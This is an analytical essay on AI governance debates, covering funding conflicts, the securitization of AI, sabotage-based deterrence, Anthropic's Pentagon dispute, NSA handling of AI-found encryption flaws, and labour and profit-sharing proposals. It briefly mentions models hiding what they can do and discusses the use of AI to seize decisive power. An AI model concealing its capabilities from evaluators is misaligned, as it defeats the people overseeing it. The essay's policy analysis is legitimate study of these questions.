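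Gebru's own institute started with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society. In October 2025, ten foundations, Ford and MacArthur among them, promised $500 million over five years to give the public more say over AI. Some foundation money also comes from the technology industry. One of the ten, Mozilla, has long depended on payments from Google for search traffic, and Omidyar made his fortune at eBay. In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, Crary (2026) warns that philanthropy can launder reputations and that even honest attempts to do good can go wrong.

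The two communities' conflicts of interest differ in what a funder stands to lose. The Ford Foundation would lose almost nothing if a grantee's report led Congress to pause frontier training, while a donor who still held Anthropic shares might lose a large part of the money set aside for future grants. Ford's grantees are instead tempted to find fault with companies, because a foundation that wants to curb corporate power may be slow to renew a grant to someone who finds that a company behaved well. Donors with Anthropic shares could remove much of their conflict by selling the shares before they give, though they would miss any later gains.

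## Whether AI should be treated as a national security matter

Employees and donors can press one AI company to be careful, but they can't make its rivals stop, as a government can. Military and intelligence officials have the most practice in guarding dangerous knowledge, and in 2026 they gained more say over what American AI companies could do. Some people in AI safety had wanted this for years. Others, in both AI safety and AI ethics, fear that it will speed up the race or shift the danger onto people who have no say.

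### How an issue becomes a security issue

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that people turn issues into security issues by persuasion, a process they called securitization. Someone with authority declares a threat, real or not, to the survival of something valued, such as a nation. If an audience accepts this, leaders can take measures that the public would normally reject, such as secrecy or detention without trial.

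Car crashes killed about 42,000 people in the United States in 2001, and the September 11 attacks killed about 3,000. Americans left the crashes to road engineers and insurers, while their government responded to the attacks with war abroad and mass surveillance at home. In *Climate Change and Global Security*, Martin (2022) describes the usual objection to treating an issue as a security threat (securitization), which is that it gives the executive more power and leads to secrecy, state violence and the suspension of individual rights.

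People who treat AI as a security matter disagree about what the threat is. The researchers who signed the 2023 statement on extinction named AI itself as a threat to humanity, while others are concerned about China's threat to the United States. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China took the second view and recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to reach human-level AI first. Exceptional measures already in place include controls on exports of advanced chips, which began in 2022. Companies also ask for exceptions that benefit them. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America could lose the race if copyright law kept its companies from training on protected works.

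Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examined 25 American texts on AI from government, technical organisations and the press. They distinguished the language of threat, which involves an enemy and an emergency, from the language of risk, which involves causes and precautions. Regulation came up alongside risk 66 times and alongside threat only 7 times, although the texts mentioned risk only three times as often as threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour managing AI as a risk, through ordinary regulation. Their study is about how people talk about AI, so it provides weaker evidence about the laws that follow.

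### The case for putting the state in charge

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for security-led control in "Situational Awareness" (2024). He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run enormous numbers of copies and fit a decade of progress into a year. The resulting systems might give one country a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over a rival with nuclear weapons. But he argued that AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal the key model just as this acceleration began. He concluded that the US government would have to take charge.

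He also argued on safety grounds that a country two months ahead of its rival has to rush, while a country two years ahead can spend six months making sure its systems are under control. And he preferred that the most powerful weapon in history be controlled by a government with courts, elections and a military chain of command rather than by a handful of executives. Anyone who fears that a company executive could use AI to seize power has reason to take this second argument seriously, although a head of state could do the same.

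Aschenbrenner's forecasts have held up well, since AI already speeds up AI research. The pause for safety is the weaker part of his plan. Officials would have to slow down after persuading the country that its survival depended on speed. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, and by late 1944 the Allies had found that Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason.

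In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, rejected an American crash programme to build superintelligence. They argued that China would notice the huge data centres and might attack them. They proposed deterrence by sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that sees a rival seeking AI dominance would start by spying on the project. It could then secretly interfere with training, attack the data centre's power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. If every state expects this, none gains by racing ahead. They also proposed keeping advanced chips and models away from terrorists and making more chips in the United States.

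Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. Under this plan, a state has to strike before its rival succeeds, and it has to guess how close the rival is. Bombing a data centre also doesn't destroy what the researchers know, or copies of a model stored elsewhere. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret weapons programme. States that fear sabotage may hide their AI projects too, which would make outside safety checks harder. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope instead that the prospect of sabotage will push rivals toward agreements that let each verify what the other is doing.

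### What happens to safety standards

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race and of extinction has weakened the standards for military AI. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of ordinary life. Experts would calculate the danger, but in a democracy the public and its representatives would decide how much to accept. The United States developed such limits during the Cold War, so competition with a dangerous rival doesn't require a country to give them up.

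Engineers turn a limit of this kind into a target for a particular system. At the strictest level that Khlaaf and Myers West describe, a safety function may fail at most once in 10,000 times when someone needs it. To be 95% confident of meeting that target by testing alone, engineers would need $n$ tests without a single failure, where

$$(1 - 0.0001)^n \leq 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \approx 30{,}000$$

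The tests would also have to resemble the conditions in which soldiers will use the system. AI companies more often test what a model can do in general, for example by asking it to solve puzzles or trying to provoke harmful answers. They have borrowed the term "safety case", which in engineering means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one specific use. Khlaaf and Myers West worry that officials will see the term and assume that a model has met the engineering standard. They criticise a Pentagon task force and Britain's AI Security Institute for relying on these general tests.

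Khlaaf and Myers West make a sound point about evidence, because a model that can find flaws in cryptography may still misidentify a vehicle. But the general tests have a different purpose, which is to check whether a model could help someone do great damage. Khlaaf and Myers West call many such capabilities speculative, a claim that has become hard to defend. They also blame "AI safety" proponents as a group for speeding up military use, which is unfair to the many who oppose it.

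Anthropic wanted stricter limits on military use of its AI than the US Defense Department did. It refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for the weapons and that the surveillance would violate fundamental rights. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that officials more typically give this label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments. President Trump also banned Anthropic from the whole government.

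Two courts then acted as what Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call the audience, and they disagreed. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a judge in San Francisco ruled in August that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The Reuters report in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company asked the full court in October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually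 unchecked power" over contractors.

The majority had a point about reliability, since soldiers can't depend on software that might stop during a mission. Many people would also rather have an elected government than a company decide what the army may do. But the Pentagon could have bought its AI elsewhere. By adding a label that Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars, officials used national security to punish a safety restriction and gave every other developer a reason not to insist on limits.

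Security priorities also affect which harms governments study. Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, chose the Munich Security Conference to announce the AI Security Institute's new name and that it would no longer focus on bias. The institute continued to test for catastrophic risks, so safety researchers lost little. But two months earlier, in December 2024, The Guardian had revealed that a government program for detecting benefit fraud picked out people unevenly by age, disability and nationality. Britain has regulators for discrimination, but they lack the institute's access to the newest models.

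### Whether national rivalry defeats cooperation

Khlaaf and Myers West accept that national security matters and argue that weak standards damage it. A different criticism is about treating the nation as the thing to protect. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked in his dissertation why states so often fail to act against dangers to all of humanity. The forum post *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)* reproduces the abstract. Sears argued that leaders choose between protecting humanity and protecting the nation, and that cooperation fails when the great powers fear one another more than the shared danger. He thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, how much influence the advocates of each choice had at home, and what leaders believed about the threat.

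In 2024 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum used Sears's theory against Aschenbrenner. The critic found that "Situational Awareness" mentions national security 31 times and humanity 6 times, and treats China as the main threat. The critic argued that leaders who accept this view will see a pause as surrender, even if they are ahead, and that their rivals will do the same. The race Aschenbrenner predicts would then happen partly because people believed him.

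Sears studied three cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the 1972 ban on biological weapons, and AI since 2014. The atomic energy case fits his theory fairly well. In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis Jones, 2025, *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*). Baruch wanted an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work before the United States gave up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither country would act first and trust the other to follow, and the plan failed.

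However, Baruch's speech was about humanity, and it didn't help. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb the year before. The rivalry seems to have caused the national framing at least as much as the reverse, in which case choosing better words would achieve little. Uchaev and Kvartalnov's *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* offers another explanation, which is that in a world of separate states, policymakers tend to "eternalize" global dangers, treating them as a lasting condition rather than an emergency to end. Lewis Jones similarly argues that governments find the routine of nuclear deterrence reassuring, which makes it hard to give up.

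Biological weapons are a poor fit because national self-interest helped both to create the treaty banning them and to wreck it. President Nixon gave them up in 1969 largely because his advisers thought they added little to America's nuclear weapons and might spread to poorer countries. His decision led to the treaty within three years, but the Soviet fear that America was cheating helped to wreck it. The AI case can't settle the matter because nobody knows how it will end.

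Other Cold War agreements count against a simple version of the theory. The superpowers banned most nuclear tests in 1963 and limited their missile defences in 1972, though each was thinking mainly of its own security. By then neither expected to win a nuclear war, whereas in 1946 the United States alone had the bomb. Cooperation may depend less on whether leaders put the nation first than on whether they think they can win. If so, the most harmful part of Aschenbrenner's argument is his claim that the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage, though that claim might be true.

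Putting humanity first has dangers too. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether Sears's approach would protect humanity or extend power across the globe. Bostrom's "freedom tags", for example, would be a more exceptional measure than anything Aschenbrenner proposed.

### Secrecy and the cryptography findings

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, making voluntary commitments on safety. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Audits are an ordinary tool of regulation, but Trump chose Jay Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, to lead his AI task force.

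Those agencies were already more involved than the public knew. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, asked the companies to pause this research, partly because it feared that China would steal the results. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November, according to a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

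On 2 December the government urged organisations to move faster to new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the new standards were unaffected and the public faced no immediate threat. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

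This secrecy probably reduced the risk of an attack in the short run. Criminals did not get instructions, and the warning gave defenders time. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than previously planned, and Google and Mozilla have also sped up their transitions.

But some of the risk moved to people outside the circle. A hospital that doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't decide which systems to replace first. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) points out that the official texts made this harder. Three federal bodies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA's own notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat".

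The NSA's two jobs can also conflict, because a flaw that endangers Americans may help the agency to spy. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the security expert Christopher Soghoian, who complains that outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge. The agency's record is mixed. In the 1970s it helped IBM strengthen an encryption standard against a method of attack that academics did not publish until about 1990, but it also pressed for a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break by brute force. Decades later it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use. Hackers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and released it in 2017, and within weeks other attackers had used it to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts.

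Geo News reports that the NSA is considering lasting rules. Researchers at AI companies might need American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any important finding first. Some foreign cryptographers could then lose access to their own results. Soghoian expects the plan to fail, since foreign companies will carry on and "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Two companies found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could as well. The pause has already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and by some estimates Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. Although a short delay to help defenders is easy to justify, a long one could leave foreign attackers ahead of American defenders.

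VandeHei also reports that the administration has secretly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. This may be very encouraging to people worried about catastrophe, because it shows that a government can stop an AI company from releasing a model. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted because the models were dangerous, and the same administration had, in one judge's view, punished Anthropic for its opinions.

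### Whether only states can enforce limits

People who favour a security-led approach can reply that there is no alternative to the state. Companies can't search one another's data centres, fine a rival or stop smugglers from shipping chips abroad. Anthropic dropped its promise to halt training unilaterally because competitors would carry on. Yet when the NSA asked, three competitors reportedly stopped the same line of research within a few months. Altman, whose company was one of the three, later said that the government should make decisions about such sensitive work.

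International agreements need security agencies too. The United States and the Soviet Union used spy satellites to check compliance with their 1972 arms agreements, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. An agreement to limit AI training would probably need intelligence officers to look for hidden data centres. This weakens the contrast between protecting the nation and protecting humanity, because the same agencies could do both.

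None of this requires the rules themselves to be secret. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors under published rules and holds public hearings, but keeps the details of how guards protect the sites confidential. Governments could handle AI similarly. Congress could require officials to report how many models they have blocked and on what grounds, and give companies a right of appeal, without revealing weaknesses in encryption.

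## Worker power or shared profits as the answer to job losses

A government that can block dangerous models still has to decide what to do about models that work as intended and replace workers. AI companies and many people in AI safety have mostly proposed sharing the profits through taxes, public funds and cash payments. Unions and structural critics mostly want workers to have a say in whether and how their employers use AI. The choice between these approaches depends partly on how many people are losing work and who they are.

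### What is happening to jobs

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Goldman Sachs economists (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month.

The count includes only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI. It misses teams that shrink as people leave, and jobs that employers decide not to advertise. It may also include cuts with other causes, since investors would rather hear about AI than about weak sales. Goldman's own model put the net loss in June at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. The number of announced cuts also varies widely from month to month. In a separate count, the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May, a record, but only 1,265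 in October.

Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers can retrain as electricians in time to get one.

The clearest evidence of harm concerns people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used payroll records covering millions of Americans. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace:

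$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the economy shows no widespread displacement. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising in those where AI mostly assists workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show smaller gaps. But the gap remains when they leave out technology companies, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

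Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over fare worst after AI layoffs, with job searches lasting about five weeks longer. Goldman also expects much larger losses and thinks AI could displace one in 11 workers, but that companies will probably wait for a recession to make the cuts, as they have with earlier kinds of automation (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026).

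### A promise to share extreme profits

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) made the best-known profit-sharing proposal from AI safety in *The Windfall Clause*. Most of them worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. A company that signs the clause promises to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could explain them. The rates rise in bands, like income tax rates, but the bands depend on the company's profits as a share of world output.

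O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would owe $488 billion:

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
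| Over 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

This donation would be gigantic, but it would be less than 10% of the company's profit and come to about $49 for each of the 10 billion people who may be alive by then. At today's world output of roughly $120 trillion, a company earning $200 billion a year would owe only $800 million.

O'Keefe and colleagues keep the cost low because they want companies to sign while a windfall still seems unlikely. They calculate that if a company has a 1% chance of earning that $5 trillion, signing costs it about $650 million in today's terms, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

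"The Windfall Clause" proposes that AI companies commit to sharing extreme profits. It accepts that taxation might be better overall, but the clause needs only a company's consent, while a tax needs a political majority. A company could also spend the money in poor countries, where it would do more good. The paper raises the concern that companies would find ways around their commitments. OpenAI's decision to abolish its cap on investors' returns, a similar promise, suggests that the concern is justified.

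*Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing AI's profits as separate from sharing decisions about it. The Windfall Clause shares only the profits, so someone who received $49 from the fund would have no influence over the company that paid it.

### What the companies propose

In April 2026 OpenAI published "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", a 13-page paper that proposes taxes on automated labour, trials of a 32-hour working week and a public wealth fund partly paid for by AI companies (The Next Web). Every citizen would have a stake in the fund. The paper also proposes a formal way for workers to influence how employers use AI (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper*). OpenAI calls the ideas a starting point for discussion on the web page that introduces the paper (*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

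A critic quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) thought the paper deserved to be taken seriously, but warned that OpenAI is "the most interested party" in the outcome. OpenAI later suggested giving the government shares in AI companies, and Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) reported industry estimates of 1% to 5%. Altman has reportedly since rejected the idea in private.

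In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei begins with measures to slow job losses. Wage insurance would make up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives would reward employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would consider a basic income funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains.

Anthropic turned this into a plan with three levels. At about 5% unemployment, the government would help people retrain and let individual savings accounts hold shares in AI companies. At 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, the government would need new taxes and perhaps a basic income or a public wealth fund. Anthropic also promised $350 million for research and fellowships.

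The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for a response to the harm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because a graduate who gives up on an office career and waits tables still counts as employed. Anthropic recognises part of this problem and says governments should also watch wages and underemployment. It wants workers and unions to help shape its proposals, but the proposals would give them no power to refuse a particular use of AI.

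### A public stake in the AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger transfer. According to Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the bill he introduced in June 2026 would tax the largest AI companies once, at 50%, and take the payment in shares. The tax would cover companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, and companies such as Google would have to separate their AI business from the rest. The shares would go into a public fund, which Sanders values at $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5% a year, enough at first to give everyone in America more than $1,000. With a population of about 342 million, the sum works:

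$$\frac{0.05 \times \$7 \text{ trillion}}{342 \text{ million}} = \frac{\$350 \text{ billion}}{342 \text{ million}} \approx \$1{,}020$$

The direct payments would use up the whole $350 billion, leaving nothing for the health care, education and housing that Sanders also wants the fund to support.

It's also unclear where the cash would come from. The fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders expects the companies to pay dividends but acknowledges that many of them make no profit (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Companies normally pay the same dividend on every share, so to give the fund $350 billion they would have to give the other shareholders $350 billion too. The $700 billion total is more than Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together earned in 2025. Cameron (2026) notes in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that a 5% dividend is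 about ten times what technology companies typically pay. At 0.5%, each American would get about $100 a year.

The bill also transfers power. *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the bill, says that a commission would use the fund's votes to block company decisions that hurt Americans. Half of the votes would normally be enough to stop a proposal but not to pass one. Sanders told reporters that the commission could try to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses. People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank that defends the plan, lists the ability to steer companies as one of three main justifications for it.

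Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from a list provided by Congress, would hold this power. One would represent labour and another would have expertise in AI safety. Nurses and warehouse workers would gain no say over their own employers. The commissioners would have to protect both workers' welfare and the fund's finances, and these goals conflict if companies profit by replacing workers.

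The fund would pay only Americans. Sanders justifies it by saying that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity", but the workers in Nairobi who labelled violent text for OpenAI would receive nothing.

### Objections to public ownership

Some of the strongest objections come from people who share Bernie Sanders's aims. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that public ownership would give the government a reason to relax the rules, because it would gain whenever the companies became more valuable. They prefer remedies such as AI models developed by the public sector and a tax on AI's energy use.

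Norway's oil fund largely avoids this conflict by owning small stakes in thousands of foreign companies. Sanders's fund would own half of a few companies that its own government regulates. OpenAI's version looks more like Norway's, since it would hold "diversified, long-term assets", according to the plan quoted in Moneywise. A diversified fund would be safer for the public, but it would give the public little control over AI.

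CEPR, a progressive research institute, considers AI shares a bubble and fears that the fund would inflate it, helping billionaires sell at high prices. That objection applies more to a fund that buys shares than to one that takes them as a tax. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* warns that AI companies could use a small government stake of 1% to 5% as "political insurance", and argues that the law should state that such a stake gives them no protection from antitrust, liability or safety rules.

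The free-market R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026) points to the troubled history of government stakes in technology companies. A president could also misuse the votes that come with such stakes. The Trump administration tried to punish Anthropic for limiting military use of its models, and a commission friendly to the White House could have pressured the company from within.

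A government's stake in a company doesn't have to provide both money and control. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which forms of ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. Non-voting shares would bring in money without control, while a "golden share" does the reverse. For example, the one the US government received in U.S. Steel in 2025 lets it veto certain decisions but pays no dividends.

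A fund that owned half of every large American AI company might also slow the race between them, because it would profit whichever one won. But it would have much less reason to slow them down if a Chinese company might win instead.

### Bargaining over the technology

Worker power in this debate means being able to bargain over whether an employer uses AI, what it uses AI for, and who benefits. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* argues that most American workers can't do this, partly because they depend on their employers for health insurance and pensions. Only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union. American law often requires employers to negotiate only the effects of a business decision, such as severance pay, not the decision itself. German works councils have more control and can stop an employer from introducing equipment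 that monitors employees until the two sides agree on terms.

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, won the best-known contract on AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike. The contract gave the guild control over how its members used AI without banning it. Studios could not credit AI as a writer or treat its output as source material, which would have let them pay people less for rewriting it. They also had to tell writers if any material they provided came from AI. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed, but the studio could not require it.

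The contract left open whether studios or technology companies could train AI on writers' scripts. In December 2024 the guild urged the studios to sue companies that had trained AI on the studios' films and programmes. Six months later, Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company Midjourney. The guild could bargain with the studios but not with AI developers, so it had to rely on the studios to defend its members' work.

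The contract also could not guarantee work. Members of the guild's western branch held 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the one before, mainly because of the strike and because studios were making fewer shows. Other unions still followed the guild's example. Video-game performers struck for almost a year and in 2025 won rules that require a company to get their consent before making a digital copy of them.

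National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, campaigns over patients' safety as well as jobs. Its members protested against AI at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco in 2024. In a union survey of about 2,300 nurses that year, half said their employers used software to rate how sick patients were, and about two-thirds of those said the ratings differed from their own judgement. The ratings can determine how many nurses work a shift. The respondents were probably more critical of AI than nurses in general, and a disagreement doesn't show who was right. But the nurse is in the room with the patient and can notice things that the software can't.

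The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, made collective bargaining central to the AI principles it published in October 2025. It also wants workers to take part in research and development. In 2023 it formed a partnership with Microsoft, which agreed to stay neutral when certain workers try to unionise.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson offer a theory for this approach in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that new technology raises wages only if it makes employers want more workers and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Suppose a call centre buys software that handles half of its calls and dismisses half of its staff. Output per remaining worker doubles, but the centre has no new reason to hire. If it instead bought software that helped its agents solve harder problems, each extra agent would be worth more.

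Acemoglu and Johnson think powerful people choose whether technology automates work or assists workers, and that workers can change that choice. British textile mills became far more productive from the late 18th century, but wages hardly rose for decades. They attribute the later gains partly to industries that needed more workers and partly to unions and political reform. Other historians put more weight on war, food prices and a growing population. The finding that young people's jobs are declining where AI automates tasks, but not where it assists workers, fits the view that the effect on workers depends on how technology is used. It doesn't show that unions would get employers to use AI to assist workers.

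### Evidence on cash and on representation

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped start and fund, ran one of the largest American tests of unconditional cash. It recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes in Texas and Illinois. Starting in late 2020, it gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years and gave the others $50 a month.

Eva Vivalt and colleagues published the results on work in July 2024. Recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. They spent much of the time they gained on leisure. Their incomes excluding the payments were about $1,500 a year lower. They received $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group, so each extra dollar reduced their other income by about 13 cents.

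Some supporters of basic income hope it will strengthen workers by letting them turn down bad jobs. In one trial of cash payments, recipients became choosier about work, but the researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs. Stress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but the benefit then faded. The trial doesn't show what would happen if everyone got the money or if AI had removed many of the jobs. The payments were also about twelve times what Sanders's fund would initially give each person.

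Studies suggest that worker representation doesn't stop automation. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 change in German law that freed newly formed companies from having workers on their boards, while older companies had to keep them. Companies with worker directors invested more in buildings and machinery, and their wages were not clearly different from those at companies without them. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found that European workplaces with employee representatives were more likely to use advanced technologies such as robots, though this is only a correlation. Workers may accept machines more readily if they trust that they will keep their jobs. Partnership on AI's *Improving Labor Transparency in AI Through Worker Inclusion* cites research by Thomas Kochan of MIT on the benefits of involving workers when companies develop and introduce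 technology.

Another German study, by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, is less encouraging for young people. It examined the spread of industrial robots between 1994 and 2014. Factory workers in exposed industries were no more likely to lose their jobs, and many moved to different work for the same employer. The loss of manufacturing jobs came entirely from employers hiring fewer young people. Germany's strong worker representation may help explain why existing workers were protected. If American unions win similar protection from AI, their members could keep their jobs while the 22-year-olds in Brynjolfsson's data still don't get hired. Cash payments can reach young people like these, who have no employer to bargain with.

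### Which would last longer

Supporters of worker power argue that a payment is only as secure as its recipients' ability to defend it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982, and Sanders cites it as a model. In 2016 the governor faced a budget shortfall and vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, cutting it from around $2,050 to $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. His successor promised to restore full payments, but the legislature has usually approved less. People who depended on a company's voluntary donation would have less power than Alaskans, who could at least vote on who governed them.

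Contracts can fail too. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers for striking illegally, although replacing them took years. AI poses a deeper problem, because it could make the strikers easy to replace. A standard model in labour economics shows how:

$$w = b + \beta(p - b)$$

Here $w$ is the hourly wage, $b$ is what the worker could earn elsewhere, $p$ is the most the employer would pay to keep the worker, and $\beta$ is the share of the difference between $b$ and $p$ that the worker can claim. Suppose $b$ is $16 and $p$ is $40. A worker without a union who can claim a quarter of the difference earns $22, and a union member who can claim three-quarters earns $34. If software can do the same work for $20 an hour, $p$ falls to $20. The worker without a union then earns $17 and the union member $19. The union member's advantage shrinks from $12 to $2, and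 it disappears if the software costs $16 or less.

This is a strong argument for not relying on strikes alone if AI may soon do most work. But cash payments aren't safe either, because someone still has to force the government to keep paying. If Drago and Laine are right that governments that get their revenue from AI will need their citizens less, payments and strikes could lose their protection at the same time.

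Employers still need most of their workers, so unions could use their current strength to win benefits that would outlast it. Dockworkers on the American West Coast did something like this in 1960. Their union let employers bring in machines and end rules that required extra workers. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund that guaranteed registered dockworkers' pay and let older ones retire early. The union used its ability to halt work as leverage to win its members a share of the savings from needing fewer of them. The deal did not include people who might have become dockworkers later.

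## Whether affected people or experts should decide

The dockworkers who agreed to the 1960 deal were also deciding for younger people who had no vote in the union. Decisions about AI affect far more people who have no say in them. Some people in AI safety would leave the hardest decisions to specialists, while many in AI ethics want the people harmed to make them.

### What experts know

One argument for letting experts decide is that it takes years of training to judge whether a model is hiding what it can do. Another is speed, since the leading companies are often only a few months apart and a citizens' assembly can take a year. Some dangers also have to be kept secret for a time. Anthropic and OpenAI could hardly have asked the public to vote on the weaknesses they found in encryption without helping attackers.

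The case for participation rests on the difference between understanding a risk and having the right to accept it. A surgeon understands an operation better than the patient does, but the patient decides whether to have it. The comparison is imperfect because the patient accepts a risk to their own body, while a decision to train a dangerous model also imposes risk on everyone who disagreed with it.

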